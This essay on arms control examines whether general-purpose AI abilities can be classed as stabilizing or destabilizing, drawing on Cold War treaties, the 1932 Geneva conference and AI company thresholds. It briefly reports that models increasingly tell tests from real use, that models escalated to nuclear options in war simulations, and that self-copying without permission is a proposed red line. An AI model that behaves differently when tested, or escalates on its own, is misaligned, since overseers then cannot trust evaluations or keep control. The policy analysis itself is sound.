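# Why general-purpose AI is hard to sort into stabilizing and destabilizing capabilities

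## What makes a weapon stabilizing, and what makes a model general-purpose

Strategic stability means that rival states have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms against each other. The idea dates from the Cold War, when American strategists asked whether particular nuclear weapons would make either superpower more likely to use its arsenal early. They judged that some would and some would not, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties limiting a few of the dangerous ones. The abilities of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models are hard to sort this way because a single model can write software, summarise documents and look for weaknesses in a computer network.

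### Stability and the second strike

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability is high when a government that expects war during a confrontation still gains nothing by striking first. Arms-race stability is high when a state feels little pressure to answer a rival's build-up with its own. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), argues that arms races depend mostly on whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. Crisis stability depends on whether it is better to attack or to wait, given the forces both sides already have.

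Writers define the wider term differently. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, bases it mainly on first-strike stability, so a situation is stable when war would start only if someone deliberately chose it. The *Introduction* to that essay's roundtable also counts the incentive to escalate to nuclear use once a conflict has begun. The definition above is broader than both because it includes the arms race.

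Much of this depends on the second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. No state can block a large nuclear attack, but launching one makes no sense if retaliation will destroy the attacker. Jervis considered this equivalent to a world in which defence beats offence. Both rivals can be secure at once, and neither gains by striking first. A state can also cancel out its rival's spending on a disarming strike by spending much less to protect its own retaliatory weapons.

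This reasoning reverses some ordinary judgments. A shield over a country's own cities sounds harmless but alarms the other side, because a government whose people are safe from retaliation is free to attack. Strategists counted a missile that can hit only cities as defensive, monstrous as it sounds, because it is useless for disarming a rival.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin based their account of arms control in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) on the idea that adversaries have shared interests to negotiate over, even as they conflict. Both sides benefit from avoiding "a war that neither side wants", holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. The book is the source of the field's most widely used definition of arms control, which Michael Krepon compared with forgotten alternatives in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*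 (2009). Under one of these, by Henry Kissinger, a control measure adds to stability if it complicates the attacker's calculations and eases the defender's. Disarmament is a separate goal, and *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from 1961, left open whether arms control would reduce the level of armament at all. Which arms each side holds may matter more than how many, so arms control requires some way of telling stabilizing arms from destabilizing ones.

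### Telling one weapon from another

Jervis explained why the distinction matters. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size also threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, whatever Britain intended.

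Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence is stronger than offence, and almost disappears when states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A state can then protect itself without threatening others. Peaceful states can recognise one another by the arms they buy, and they get warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. They can also agree to ban offensive arms. The two variables give four possible worlds. In the worst, offence has the advantage and looks the same as defence, so even peaceful states arm and behave like aggressors. Jervis thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. In the safest, defence has the advantage and states can see which arms are defensive.

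Jervis acknowledged that weapons are hard to sort into offensive and defensive. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga objected that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could still see that some cases fell well to one side, even without a sharp line. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon but conceded that many cases are impossible to judge. For example, Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

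Nuclear missiles are the standard example of weapons that can be sorted into stabilizing and destabilizing kinds. A silo, an underground concrete shaft, protects the missile inside it, but it can't move and the rival knows where it is. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo, and each side has 100 missiles, all in silos. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all 100 destroys 50 silos, which leaves it with no missiles while its rival has 50 to fire back. If each missile instead carries ten warheads that can fly to separate targets, one missile can destroy five silos, and 20 missiles can destroy all 100.

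| Warheads per missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Warheads the attacker has left | Warheads the victim has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 800 | 0 |

If a missile carries *m* warheads and a silo takes *k* warheads to destroy, one missile destroys *m*/*k* silos. When that ratio is below one, a first strike uses up more missiles than it destroys. When it is above one, the side that fires first gains an advantage. Both governments can calculate this, so in that case each has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it only wants to avoid being hit, and each knows the other has the same reason. Jervis expected such a world to tempt peaceful states, as well as aggressors, to pre-empt.

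The calculation does not apply when the same ten-warhead missiles are on submarines, because an attacker cannot aim two warheads at a vessel it cannot find. The threat to missile submarines comes from sensors and hunting vessels, not from the other side's submarine missiles. One side can therefore add missiles at sea without endangering the other side's, and the other side has no military need to respond. This helps arms-race stability as well as crisis stability.

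Jervis attached conditions even here. A state may want anti-submarine forces simply to protect merchant ships. And the argument weakens if leaders believe they can keep a nuclear war limited, or that the side with more missiles wins political disputes. The example also shows that the classification depends on more than hardware, since moving a missile from a silo to a submarine changes how it is classified.

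Still, sorting works as well as it does for missiles because four conditions roughly hold. Sorting any technology by its effect on stability requires similar conditions.

- The object is separable from others. Negotiators can restrict missiles with many warheads and leave single-warhead missiles and satellite launchers alone.
- Its properties are known in advance. Engineers decide how many warheads a missile will carry, so strategists can do the sum before anyone deploys it.
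- Its effect is similar whoever holds it. Ten warheads threaten five silos in either superpower's hands.
- Its presence is visible to a rival. Silos are large and take time to build, although counting the warheads inside a missile is harder than counting silos.

Many weapons met these conditions only in part. Tanks carried Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but they could also have stopped it if France had held its own together in reserve, so their effect depended heavily on who used them and how. Effects were also hard to foresee. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) recounts that the governments that banned the bombing of "undefended" cities in 1907 did not expect air defences to prove so weak. An AI capability need not meet the conditions perfectly to be worth sorting, but it would have to meet them well enough for two suspicious governments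 to act on the result.

### One model, several things to judge

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task, civilian and military, without being rebuilt for each. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's guidance, defines it as a model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and fit for many different products. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers start with a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the connections each time the network makes a mistake. This gives the model a broad base of information. Further training then refines the model for particular purposes.

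Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows, but nobody writes them for a neural network. Training produces whatever internal patterns reduce the network's errors, and developers learn what the finished model can do by testing it afterwards.

People who talk about "an AI capability" often conflate several things, which a single example can separate. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be unusually good at finding flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that in the company's tests the model found, among much else, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

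A capability is what a model can do when used competently, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Testers therefore try to find the most a model can do. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when staff explicitly directed it to and gave it network access. The test shows that the model has this ability, but not how often it would attack a network in ordinary use. Even "finding software flaws" involves more than one ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes discovering a weakness from developing an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it), and an attacker needs to do both.

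A use is the task someone applies the model to. The same capability can serve different uses. For example, the maintainers of OpenBSD could use a report of the 27-year-old flaw to repair it, while an intruder could use the same report to bring down a company's network.

Deployment covers who has access to a model, what tools and safeguards it comes with, and what defences it faces. Anthropic first released Mythos Preview to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. Tools matter as much as access. For the flaw-hunting tests, Carlini and colleagues placed the model in a sealed computing environment with the target program, asked it in a single paragraph to find a vulnerability, and ran many copies in parallel on different files. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish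 a model from a system, which combines a model with other components such as an interface, web access or a filter that blocks harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around GPT-5 and other models.

A state's posture is how it arranges, readies and plans to use its forces. A government with access to a flaw-finding model could hoard the flaws it discovers for use on the first day of a war, or it could report them for repair. Another government might fear that a rival would use such a model to break into its systems and cut its leaders off from their nuclear forces. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. In the silo example, launch on warning means that the attacker hits empty silos, but also that a false alarm can start the war. All of this can happen without any change to the missiles or the AI model.

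Compute, short for computing power, is the physical input. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Running a finished model takes far less compute per task. The thousand runs that turned up the OpenBSD flaw and several dozen other findings cost under $20,000 in total. Training compute is an imperfect guide to capability because developers increasingly improve models by refining them after pre-training and by letting them compute for longer before answering.

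### The four conditions applied to AI

For a model like this one, each of the four conditions is in doubt. Separability is in doubt because Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to break into software. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say these improvements also make the model better at repairing flaws. A negotiator who wanted to ban the ability to exploit flaws would need to know whether a developer can remove it without removing the model's other abilities.

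It is also unclear how well anyone can know a model's properties in advance. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described its earlier model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In an experiment on attacking weaknesses in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when the experiment was rerun. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing may not catch every such jump before release.

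Whether a capability has a similar effect no matter who holds it depends on factors outside the model, including how it is deployed. Carlini and colleagues expect models that find software flaws to favour defenders eventually, as earlier automated testing tools did, but they say attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release the models carelessly. This is a developer's forecast about its own product. The same model could make a rivalry calmer or more dangerous, depending on whether the people repairing a military network get it before the people attacking it.

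Visibility may be the hardest condition to meet. A model is a file of numbers, and an observer who knows that a rival has one may still not know what it can do or how the rival uses it. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity, a technology with countless non-military applications, and consider it difficult but not hopeless to check compliance for any military capability that consists of software. Their suggestions include intrusive inspections and limits on computing hardware, which inspectors can at least find and count.

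## The case for sorting AI by capability, as weapons were sorted

A government that wants to protect strategic stability only has to identify the few AI abilities that would endanger a rival no matter who held them, not classify everything a model can do. If a model could reliably break into the network that carries launch orders to a country's nuclear missiles, that country's leaders would have to assume that their orders might not arrive in a crisis. Knowing that the model's owner was peaceful, or had bought it to repair its own networks, would do little to reassure them, because intentions can change in a day, while a new command network takes years to build. An AI system that could track hidden nuclear forces would raise the same worry.

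The argument for sorting AI by capability is that governments prepare for what a rival could do because they can't see what it intends. A capability that threatens a state's second-strike force therefore alarms that state before anyone uses it. Testers can measure capabilities at least roughly, so two states could agree on a threshold for a dangerous one and limit the models that exceed it. The argument holds even if some capabilities are hard to classify, as long as others are clear. John Simon made the same point about weapons between the wars.

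Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, come close to this position in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They describe the purpose of nuclear arms control as removing or limiting whatever created instability on both sides, and they want AI researchers to help do the same for military AI. That would require agreement on how to define, measure and verify dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that no definitions are universally accepted yet, and would rely on human oversight in the meantime. They offer a research programme, and their confidence in it comes largely from the record of the nuclear treaties.

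### What the treaties singled out

The best precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 26 May 1972. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming warheads. A nationwide shield of them would alarm a rival and push it to build more missiles to get through. The preamble to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) justifies limits on both grounds, stating that they would help to curb the race in offensive arms and make nuclear war less likely.

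Each side mainly agreed to leave almost all of its territory undefended. The treaty allowed each country to defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each, and the centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart (Department of State, 1972). The United States had to abandon a site it had begun to build in Montana. An interceptor's location mattered because defending silos protects a state's own ability to retaliate, while defending the whole country weakens the other side's.

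Negotiators defined an ABM system by its function, as any system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", partly to cover systems not yet invented. Neither side could deploy a defence based on different physical principles until the two governments had agreed on limits. For existing equipment, negotiators used a more practical rule. A missile counted as an ABM interceptor if a state had built and deployed it to intercept ballistic missiles or later tested it for that purpose, and neither side could test its ordinary anti-aircraft missiles against ballistic missiles. Tests were evidence of a capability, and the other side could hope to observe them.

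The treaty's rules on radar are the closest parallel to AI, because radar is a dual-use technology. Phased-array radars, which scan electronically instead of turning, are especially useful for missile defence, but they also serve air defence and air traffic control. The negotiators accepted that a large enough one would have "an inherent capacity for ABM use" whatever its owner had built it for. They therefore set a ceiling on a quantity they called the radar's potential:

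potential = average emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square metres)

The ceiling on a radar's average emitted power multiplied by its antenna area was three million watt-square metres. A radar that emits 30,000 watts on average through an antenna of 100 square metres is exactly at the limit. The negotiators took the number from the smaller of two large American radars then under construction in North Dakota. Two hostile governments had agreed to a capability threshold, in much the sense that AI developers now use the term.

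The two governments combined the ceiling on capability with rules about purpose and location. They exempted radars for tracking objects in space and for checking compliance with treaties, and they allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Purpose proved the easiest of the three criteria to abuse. In 1983 American satellites found a huge Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Its size and position revealed the violation, but Moscow maintained for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and admitted only in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

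The second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START II), which the United States and Russia signed in January 1993, applied the arithmetic of silos and warheads. In his message in the U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), President George H. W. Bush called land-based missiles with several independently targeted warheads "the most destabilizing type of nuclear weapons system" and described the American submarine force as stabilizing. By 2003 each side was to have at most 3,500 deployed strategic warheads. Up to 1,750 of these could be on submarine missiles, but none could be on land-based missiles that carried more than one warhead.

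The negotiators turned the distinction into things an inspector could measure. Russia could keep 90 of the silos that held its largest missile, the SS-18, for a smaller missile with a single warhead. But it had to pour five metres of concrete into the bottom of each silo and fit a ring near the top too narrow for an SS-18 to pass through.

Bush had an obvious interest in calling American submarines stabilizing, since he was asking the Senate for its consent. But the United States also agreed to take the extra warheads off its own land-based missiles, so the classification was more than a way of describing the Russian arsenal as the dangerous one. The bigger weakness of this precedent is that the treaty never took effect. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* records that the United States ratified the original agreement in 1996 but never ratified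 a later protocol that extended its deadlines. Russia withdrew after the United States left the ABM Treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty II* (2022). START II is therefore good evidence that two rivals can agree on which weapon is destabilizing, but not that their agreement will last. It also shows that the judgment about missiles with many warheads depended on limits on missile defences, since such missiles can overwhelm those defences.

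For non-nuclear arms, the main example is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990. Its negotiators wanted to remove each alliance's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. They set the same ceilings for both alliances on five kinds of equipment: 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 other armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of heavy artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. All five are useful in defence too, but the negotiators reasoned that a large offensive needs them in great numbers, and that an alliance with no more of them than its rival would find a surprise attack much harder.

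### Why the 1932 conference failed

Governments had tried something more ambitious 58 years earlier at the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932 with about sixty states. In April the conference endorsed "qualitative disarmament", which meant banning certain kinds of weapon rather than reducing the numbers of all of them. It asked its land, naval and air commissions to select the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence, or most threatening to civilians. According to the League of Nations yearbook, all three commissions reported in June that they could not agree on which weapons to include.

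The dispute over tanks shows what went wrong. Britain proposed to treat every armed and armoured vehicle of more than 25 tons as specifically offensive. France replied that only tanks of about 70 tons could attack permanent fortifications, so only those should count as offensive. Hugh Gibson, the acting head of the American delegation, reported both proposals to Washington in a telegram of 31 May. He added that the French argument seemed to contradict what he knew of France's real view, that very heavy tanks were defensive because they could not travel far.

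The experts who were supposed to settle such questions couldn't even separate tanks from armoured cars. An American colonel on the technical committee told Gibson that this failure was political. The countries defeated in the First World War wanted everyone to abolish the weapons the peace treaties denied them. France did not want limits on any kind of mechanised warfare, and Poland and Bulgaria feared losing a means of defence against a Soviet attack. The American delegation wanted tanks abolished and had its own reasons to be impatient with the experts. Still, his account fits the positions governments took in public. Britain defended a 25-ton line in May, and in July it argued that it could not give up light tanks because they made up for the small size of its volunteer army.

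A weapon's offensive value also depends on what it has to overcome. A light tank is useless against a concrete fortress but very effective against infantry in an open field, so a country with fortresses and a country without them could honestly classify it differently. The German delegation similarly argued that for a country with no air defences, every military aeroplane is offensive. The air commission also found that several leading countries used exactly the same aeroplane for bombing and scouting.

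The naval experts also failed to agree. The Hawera Star's *Disarmament Overtures* (1932), a New Zealand newspaper report based on a British wireless bulletin, says the experts' report only recorded their differing views on battleships, aircraft carriers and submarines. According to Time magazine, the French delegate Charles Dumont called Germany's new "pocket battleship" definitely offensive. His German counterpart answered by asking about the large ships that had blockaded Germany's ports during the war.

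Only the committee on chemical and bacteriological weapons produced a unanimous report, and how it did so poses a problem for sorting by capability. The League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) explains that chemicals become weapons only through their use in war, since people make and use the same substances for peaceful purposes. The committee therefore proposed to prohibit the use of any harmful substance to injure an enemy, along with devices built specially for that purpose. Its members disagreed about whether gas was offensive or defensive but decided they did not need to settle the question, because they all accepted that gas threatened civilians. They also refused to rank gases by how harmful they were, because the ranking would have needed constant updating and a state that misidentified a gas might, in good faith, accuse another of a violation.

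Chemicals resemble general-purpose AI more closely than tanks do, because most uses of chemicals are civilian. The Soviet delegation reasonably objected that a rule about wartime use leaves states free to prepare for chemical war in peacetime. This is one of the better arguments for going back to sorting by capability.

### Levy's critique and the narrower claim

The trouble at Geneva may have had a deeper cause than bad faith, which a better conference could avoid. In 1984 the political scientist Jack Levy reviewed scholarship on whether military technology favours attack or defence. He found that writers used "offensive/defensive balance" to mean many different things: the ease of conquering territory or of defeating an army, the protection of a population, the characteristics of particular weapons, the relative cost of attack and defence, or the incentive to strike first. A claim that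 holds under one of these meanings can be false or meaningless under another. Levy also found that scholars disagreed about which side technology had favoured in many periods of history, and concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful for theory.

Whether nuclear missiles favour offence or defence depends on the measure used. They favour offence more than any earlier weapon if the measure is an attacker's ability to destroy cities. But Jervis argued that they favour defence, because an attacker gains nothing as long as the victim can retaliate.

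Defenders of sorting can accept nearly all of this. Arms control does not need a general theory of offence and defence, because only one of Levy's meanings, the incentive to strike first, bears directly on crisis stability. For silo missiles, that incentive depends on a ratio that both sides can estimate. The treaties used even narrower criteria, which an inspector could count or measure: the number of warheads on a missile, the potential of a radar, the diameter of a silo.

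The 1990 conventional forces treaty shows how much this helped. It defined a battle tank as an armoured fighting vehicle that weighs at least 16.5 tonnes and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres that can turn in a full circle. No state had to persuade another that a 17-tonne tank was offensive and a 16-tonne one was not. Lighter armoured vehicles had their own category, so those built to get round the limit on tanks would in most cases have counted against another limit.

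I doubt this explains everything, though.

A countable feature makes an agreement easier to write once governments want one. The 1932 conference also turned to measurable features after its commissions failed. A July resolution supported by 41 delegations called for a maximum weight for tanks and maximum calibres for guns, but it did not specify the limits, and the conference never produced a treaty. Germany was demanding equal rights with the victors of the First World War, a dispute that no definition of a tank could settle. In 1990, the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union was willing to give up its advantage in numbers.

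Rules based on narrow features are also easier to evade. Lamberth and Scharre cite the ban on poison gas before the First World War, which covered only gas released from projectiles. Germany used canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, and so stayed within the wording. Lamberth and Scharre also point out that the complicated Cold War treaties had the advantage of limiting what states built in peacetime, not how they fought, and that most needed only two parties. An agreement on AI would probably need more governments, and the technology would change faster while the agreement was in force.

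Governments already use export controls to regulate some software by its technical features. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that control lists describe sensitive items by technical specifications and also cover software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Separate "catch-all" rules apply to unlisted software if the buyer intends it for certain uses, such as a nuclear weapon. A model trained on a weapons maker's own data may fit the control lists. A general-purpose model fits them badly because nobody designed it for a particular weapon, even though a military could build it into one. Brockmann suggests adding list entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, and having governments state more clearly which end uses should trigger controls.

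### What the AI thresholds name

AI companies have gone further than governments in writing down dangerous capabilities. They do this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of tested ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra precautions. The best-known thresholds are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. This comparison uses the versions in force at the end of 2025.

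All three cover help with biological or chemical weapons and the automation of AI research. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have formal thresholds for cyberattacks, while Anthropic listed cyber operations as an area to watch without setting a threshold. Google DeepMind also has a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and leading AI scientists, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI should never cross. The organisers' examples include both things AI systems should not be able to do and things people should not do with them.

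| Document | Entry, in paraphrase | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Capability |
| Anthropic | Substantially improving the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Capability |
| OpenAI | Giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Capability |
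| OpenAI | Automating whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | Helping with cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm | Capability, judged by its effect |
| Google DeepMind | Having sped up AI development well beyond historical rates | Use and its result |
| Red lines call | Systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission | Capability |
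| Red lines call | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Capability and deployment |
| Red lines call | Handing nuclear launch decisions to AI | Use |
| Red lines call | Using weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Use |
| Red lines call | Mass surveillance | Use |

The companies' entries are nearly all capabilities, which makes sense because a company can test a model before release but often can't see what customers do with it. Governments can forbid conduct, so the red lines call can name uses as well.

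Even the capability entries contain assumptions about the world outside the model. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools people had in 2021, and its cyber threshold refers to how well defended the target is. The delegates at Geneva had the same difficulty with tanks and fortresses.

The thresholds support part of the case for sorting by capability, because they show that developers can name an ability in advance, test for it and change their behaviour as a result. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the lower of its two weapons thresholds. Acting on that kind of doubt is sensible for a company managing its own product. Two rival governments would find it harder, because each would have to accept the other's judgment about an uncertain result, and experts disagree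 about whether tests catch abilities in time.

### Danger and instability

An AI capability that crosses a threshold for danger is not necessarily destabilizing. Helping a novice make a known pathogen could lead to an enormous number of deaths, which is a good reason for safeguards. But it has little effect on whether one nuclear power would gain by striking another first. Large states already employ experts who know how to make such pathogens, and a terrorist's pathogen does not destroy missiles in their silos. An outbreak might still affect stability indirectly, for example if a government blamed it on a rival during a crisis.

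Conversely, a model that could pick out the sound of a missile submarine from ocean noise would threaten the most secure part of a second-strike force. But it would not obviously cross any of the thresholds in the three company frameworks, because they cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI, and detecting a submarine does not directly harm anyone.

Some entries in the table do bear on relations between states, including Anthropic's threshold for state weapons programmes and automated AI research. Automated AI research is a problem for arms-race stability because a government that sees its rival's progress speeding up has a reason to speed up its own. The ability to attack well-defended networks could affect crisis stability if the networks control nuclear forces. But the entry most directly connected to nuclear war, handing launch decisions to AI, is a use of AI rather than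 a capability.

The precautions that follow from a threshold also have a different aim. When a model crosses one, the company typically strengthens its protection against theft and its filters against misuse. These measures reduce the danger from criminals, but they don't prevent the company's own government from using the model, and better protection against theft keeps the capability from rival governments. Although this may be the right policy, it gives those rivals no reason to feel safer.

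Fujimoto and Benz concentrate on risks closer to stability between states. They cite 2024 experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five off-the-shelf language models played national leaders in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. These results matter for any government considering AI advice in a crisis, but they describe how a model tends to behave once someone has put it in charge rather than what it is able to do. A government could avoid this particular risk by not giving a model that role.

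A threshold that really measured instability would have to take account of the rival's forces. Suppose a state has *N* nuclear weapons and needs *R* of them to survive an attack in order to deter one. If a cyberattack disables a share *s* of the weapons, the number left is *N*(1 − *s*). Deterrence fails when this is less than *R*, which happens when

*s* > 1 − *R*/*N*

If *R* is 10, a state with 400 weapons is safe until an attack can disable more than 97.5 percent of them, while a state with 20 is in danger once an attack can disable more than half. A model that could disable 80 percent of either arsenal would leave the larger power with 80 weapons and the smaller one with four, so only the smaller one would have reason for alarm.

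The calculation for missiles also depends on the rival, because stronger silos take more warheads to destroy. Planners could still use that calculation, because silo strength changed slowly and each side could estimate the other's. The share of weapons that a cyberattack could disable depends on the software in the rival's command network. The rival will not reveal that software and may be able to repair a flaw soon after discovering it. Testers can try a model against an imitation network, but they can't know how closely it matches the real one.

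Defenders of capability limits can fairly reply that the negotiators of 1972 picked a crude ceiling for radars without calculating how many warheads a given radar would help to intercept. The ceiling was low enough to be reassuring, and the negotiators accepted that it would restrict some harmless radars. States could likewise limit AI capabilities to well below the level that would put anyone's deterrent at risk.

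Such a limit is attractive only if it does little to restrict other useful technology. The radar ceiling met this condition, since the Department of State told the President that it would not affect any radars the United States was planning for purposes other than missile defence. A ceiling on a model's skill at attacking networks would be far less attractive if it also held back the model's ability to write software and repair flaws, and it might, because Anthropic's researchers trace all of these abilities to the same general improvements.

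## The case for judging uses

A rule about uses would not hold back a model's useful skills, because it restricts only what people do with the model.

People who prefer rules about uses see AI as an enabling technology, one that mainly improves other things, which is why Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity. Electricity powers both hospitals and missile-defence radars, but the negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty argued about the radars rather than the electricity.

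An army could use a model that recognises objects in satellite photographs to track a rival's mobile missile launchers, which would threaten the rival's second-strike force. The same army could use the model to check whether a reported attack is a false alarm, which would make war by mistake less likely. A farm ministry could use it to count wheat fields. The ability is the same in each case, so any single verdict on it would be wrong about some of its uses.

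### Which uses states might regulate

Lamberth and Scharre expect a general ban on military AI to fail. Governments don't agree on what counts as AI, so "no AI" would be a much less clear rule than "no gas". Private companies develop most AI, the technology is widely available, and many governments would have to join a ban. Lamberth and Scharre compare such a ban to nineteenth-century states agreeing to fight without any industrial technology.

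Those states did regulate particular products of industry, including exploding bullets, poison gas and submarines. Many of the rules broke down, but Lamberth and Scharre do not blame unclear definitions, since everyone knew what a submarine was. The problem was that the law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War and found that even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine.

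"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" judges a possible rule by whether states would want it and whether it could work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes any destabilizing effect. A workable rule has to be clear, states must be able to follow it and check that others do, and it should not depend on too many states taking part. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have mostly given up only the chemical ones because nuclear weapons are so much more useful. This is discouraging for strategic stability, because the same potential to help disarm a rival that makes an AI use destabilizing also makes it valuable to a military.

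Lamberth and Scharre give examples of uses to regulate but no full list. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, because an observer can't tell a "smart" one from a "dumb" one. Navies could agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels and signal before using force. Other states could observe compliance with either rule from outside. Lamberth and Scharre concede that a rival probably could not see whether a state was complying with limits on AI in nuclear command.

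In wartime, states have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, which is a reason for caution about regulating uses. At the start of the Second World War, for example, Germany and Britain both tried to bomb only military targets. In August 1940 German aircraft went off course and hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

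A rule about uses can avoid this weakness if it forbids one use completely. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently but sets no limit on a laser's power. Armies can therefore keep the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs. Lamberth and Scharre consider the ban a success so far, although blinding soldiers never had much military value.

### How chemical weapons law defines a weapon by its purpose

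The most developed rule of this kind is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It applies a test of purpose to making and storing chemicals as well as using them. This closes the gap that worried the Soviet delegation in 1932, which was that countries could prepare for chemical war in peacetime.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical attack. Armies may also use toxic chemicals in ways that don't depend on their toxicity, such as for rocket fuel.

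Because every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless an exception applies, the ban also covers poisons invented after negotiators wrote it. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The Convention's lists did not include Novichok agents until members added them in 2019, but the criterion already made them illegal as weapons.

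Nobody can inspect intentions, so the words about types and quantities matter a great deal. A defence laboratory can plausibly claim to need a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but not 50 tonnes.

The Convention's three lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that inspectors most need to watch, in amounts that depend on how much of each chemical legitimate industry uses. The schedules don't define what a weapon is.

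| List | Example | Peaceful use | Limit or reporting level | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none | At most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals per country | Declared production sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants report above 1 tonne a year | Above 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes a year |
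| None | Chlorine | Water treatment | None | None |

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit plants, compare records and take samples. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The organisation's investigators concluded that Syria's air force dropped chlorine on the towns of Saraqib and Douma in 2018. Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's lists of chemicals, but using it to harm people is still a violation. The rule did not prevent the attacks, but it gave other governments grounds to condemn Syria.

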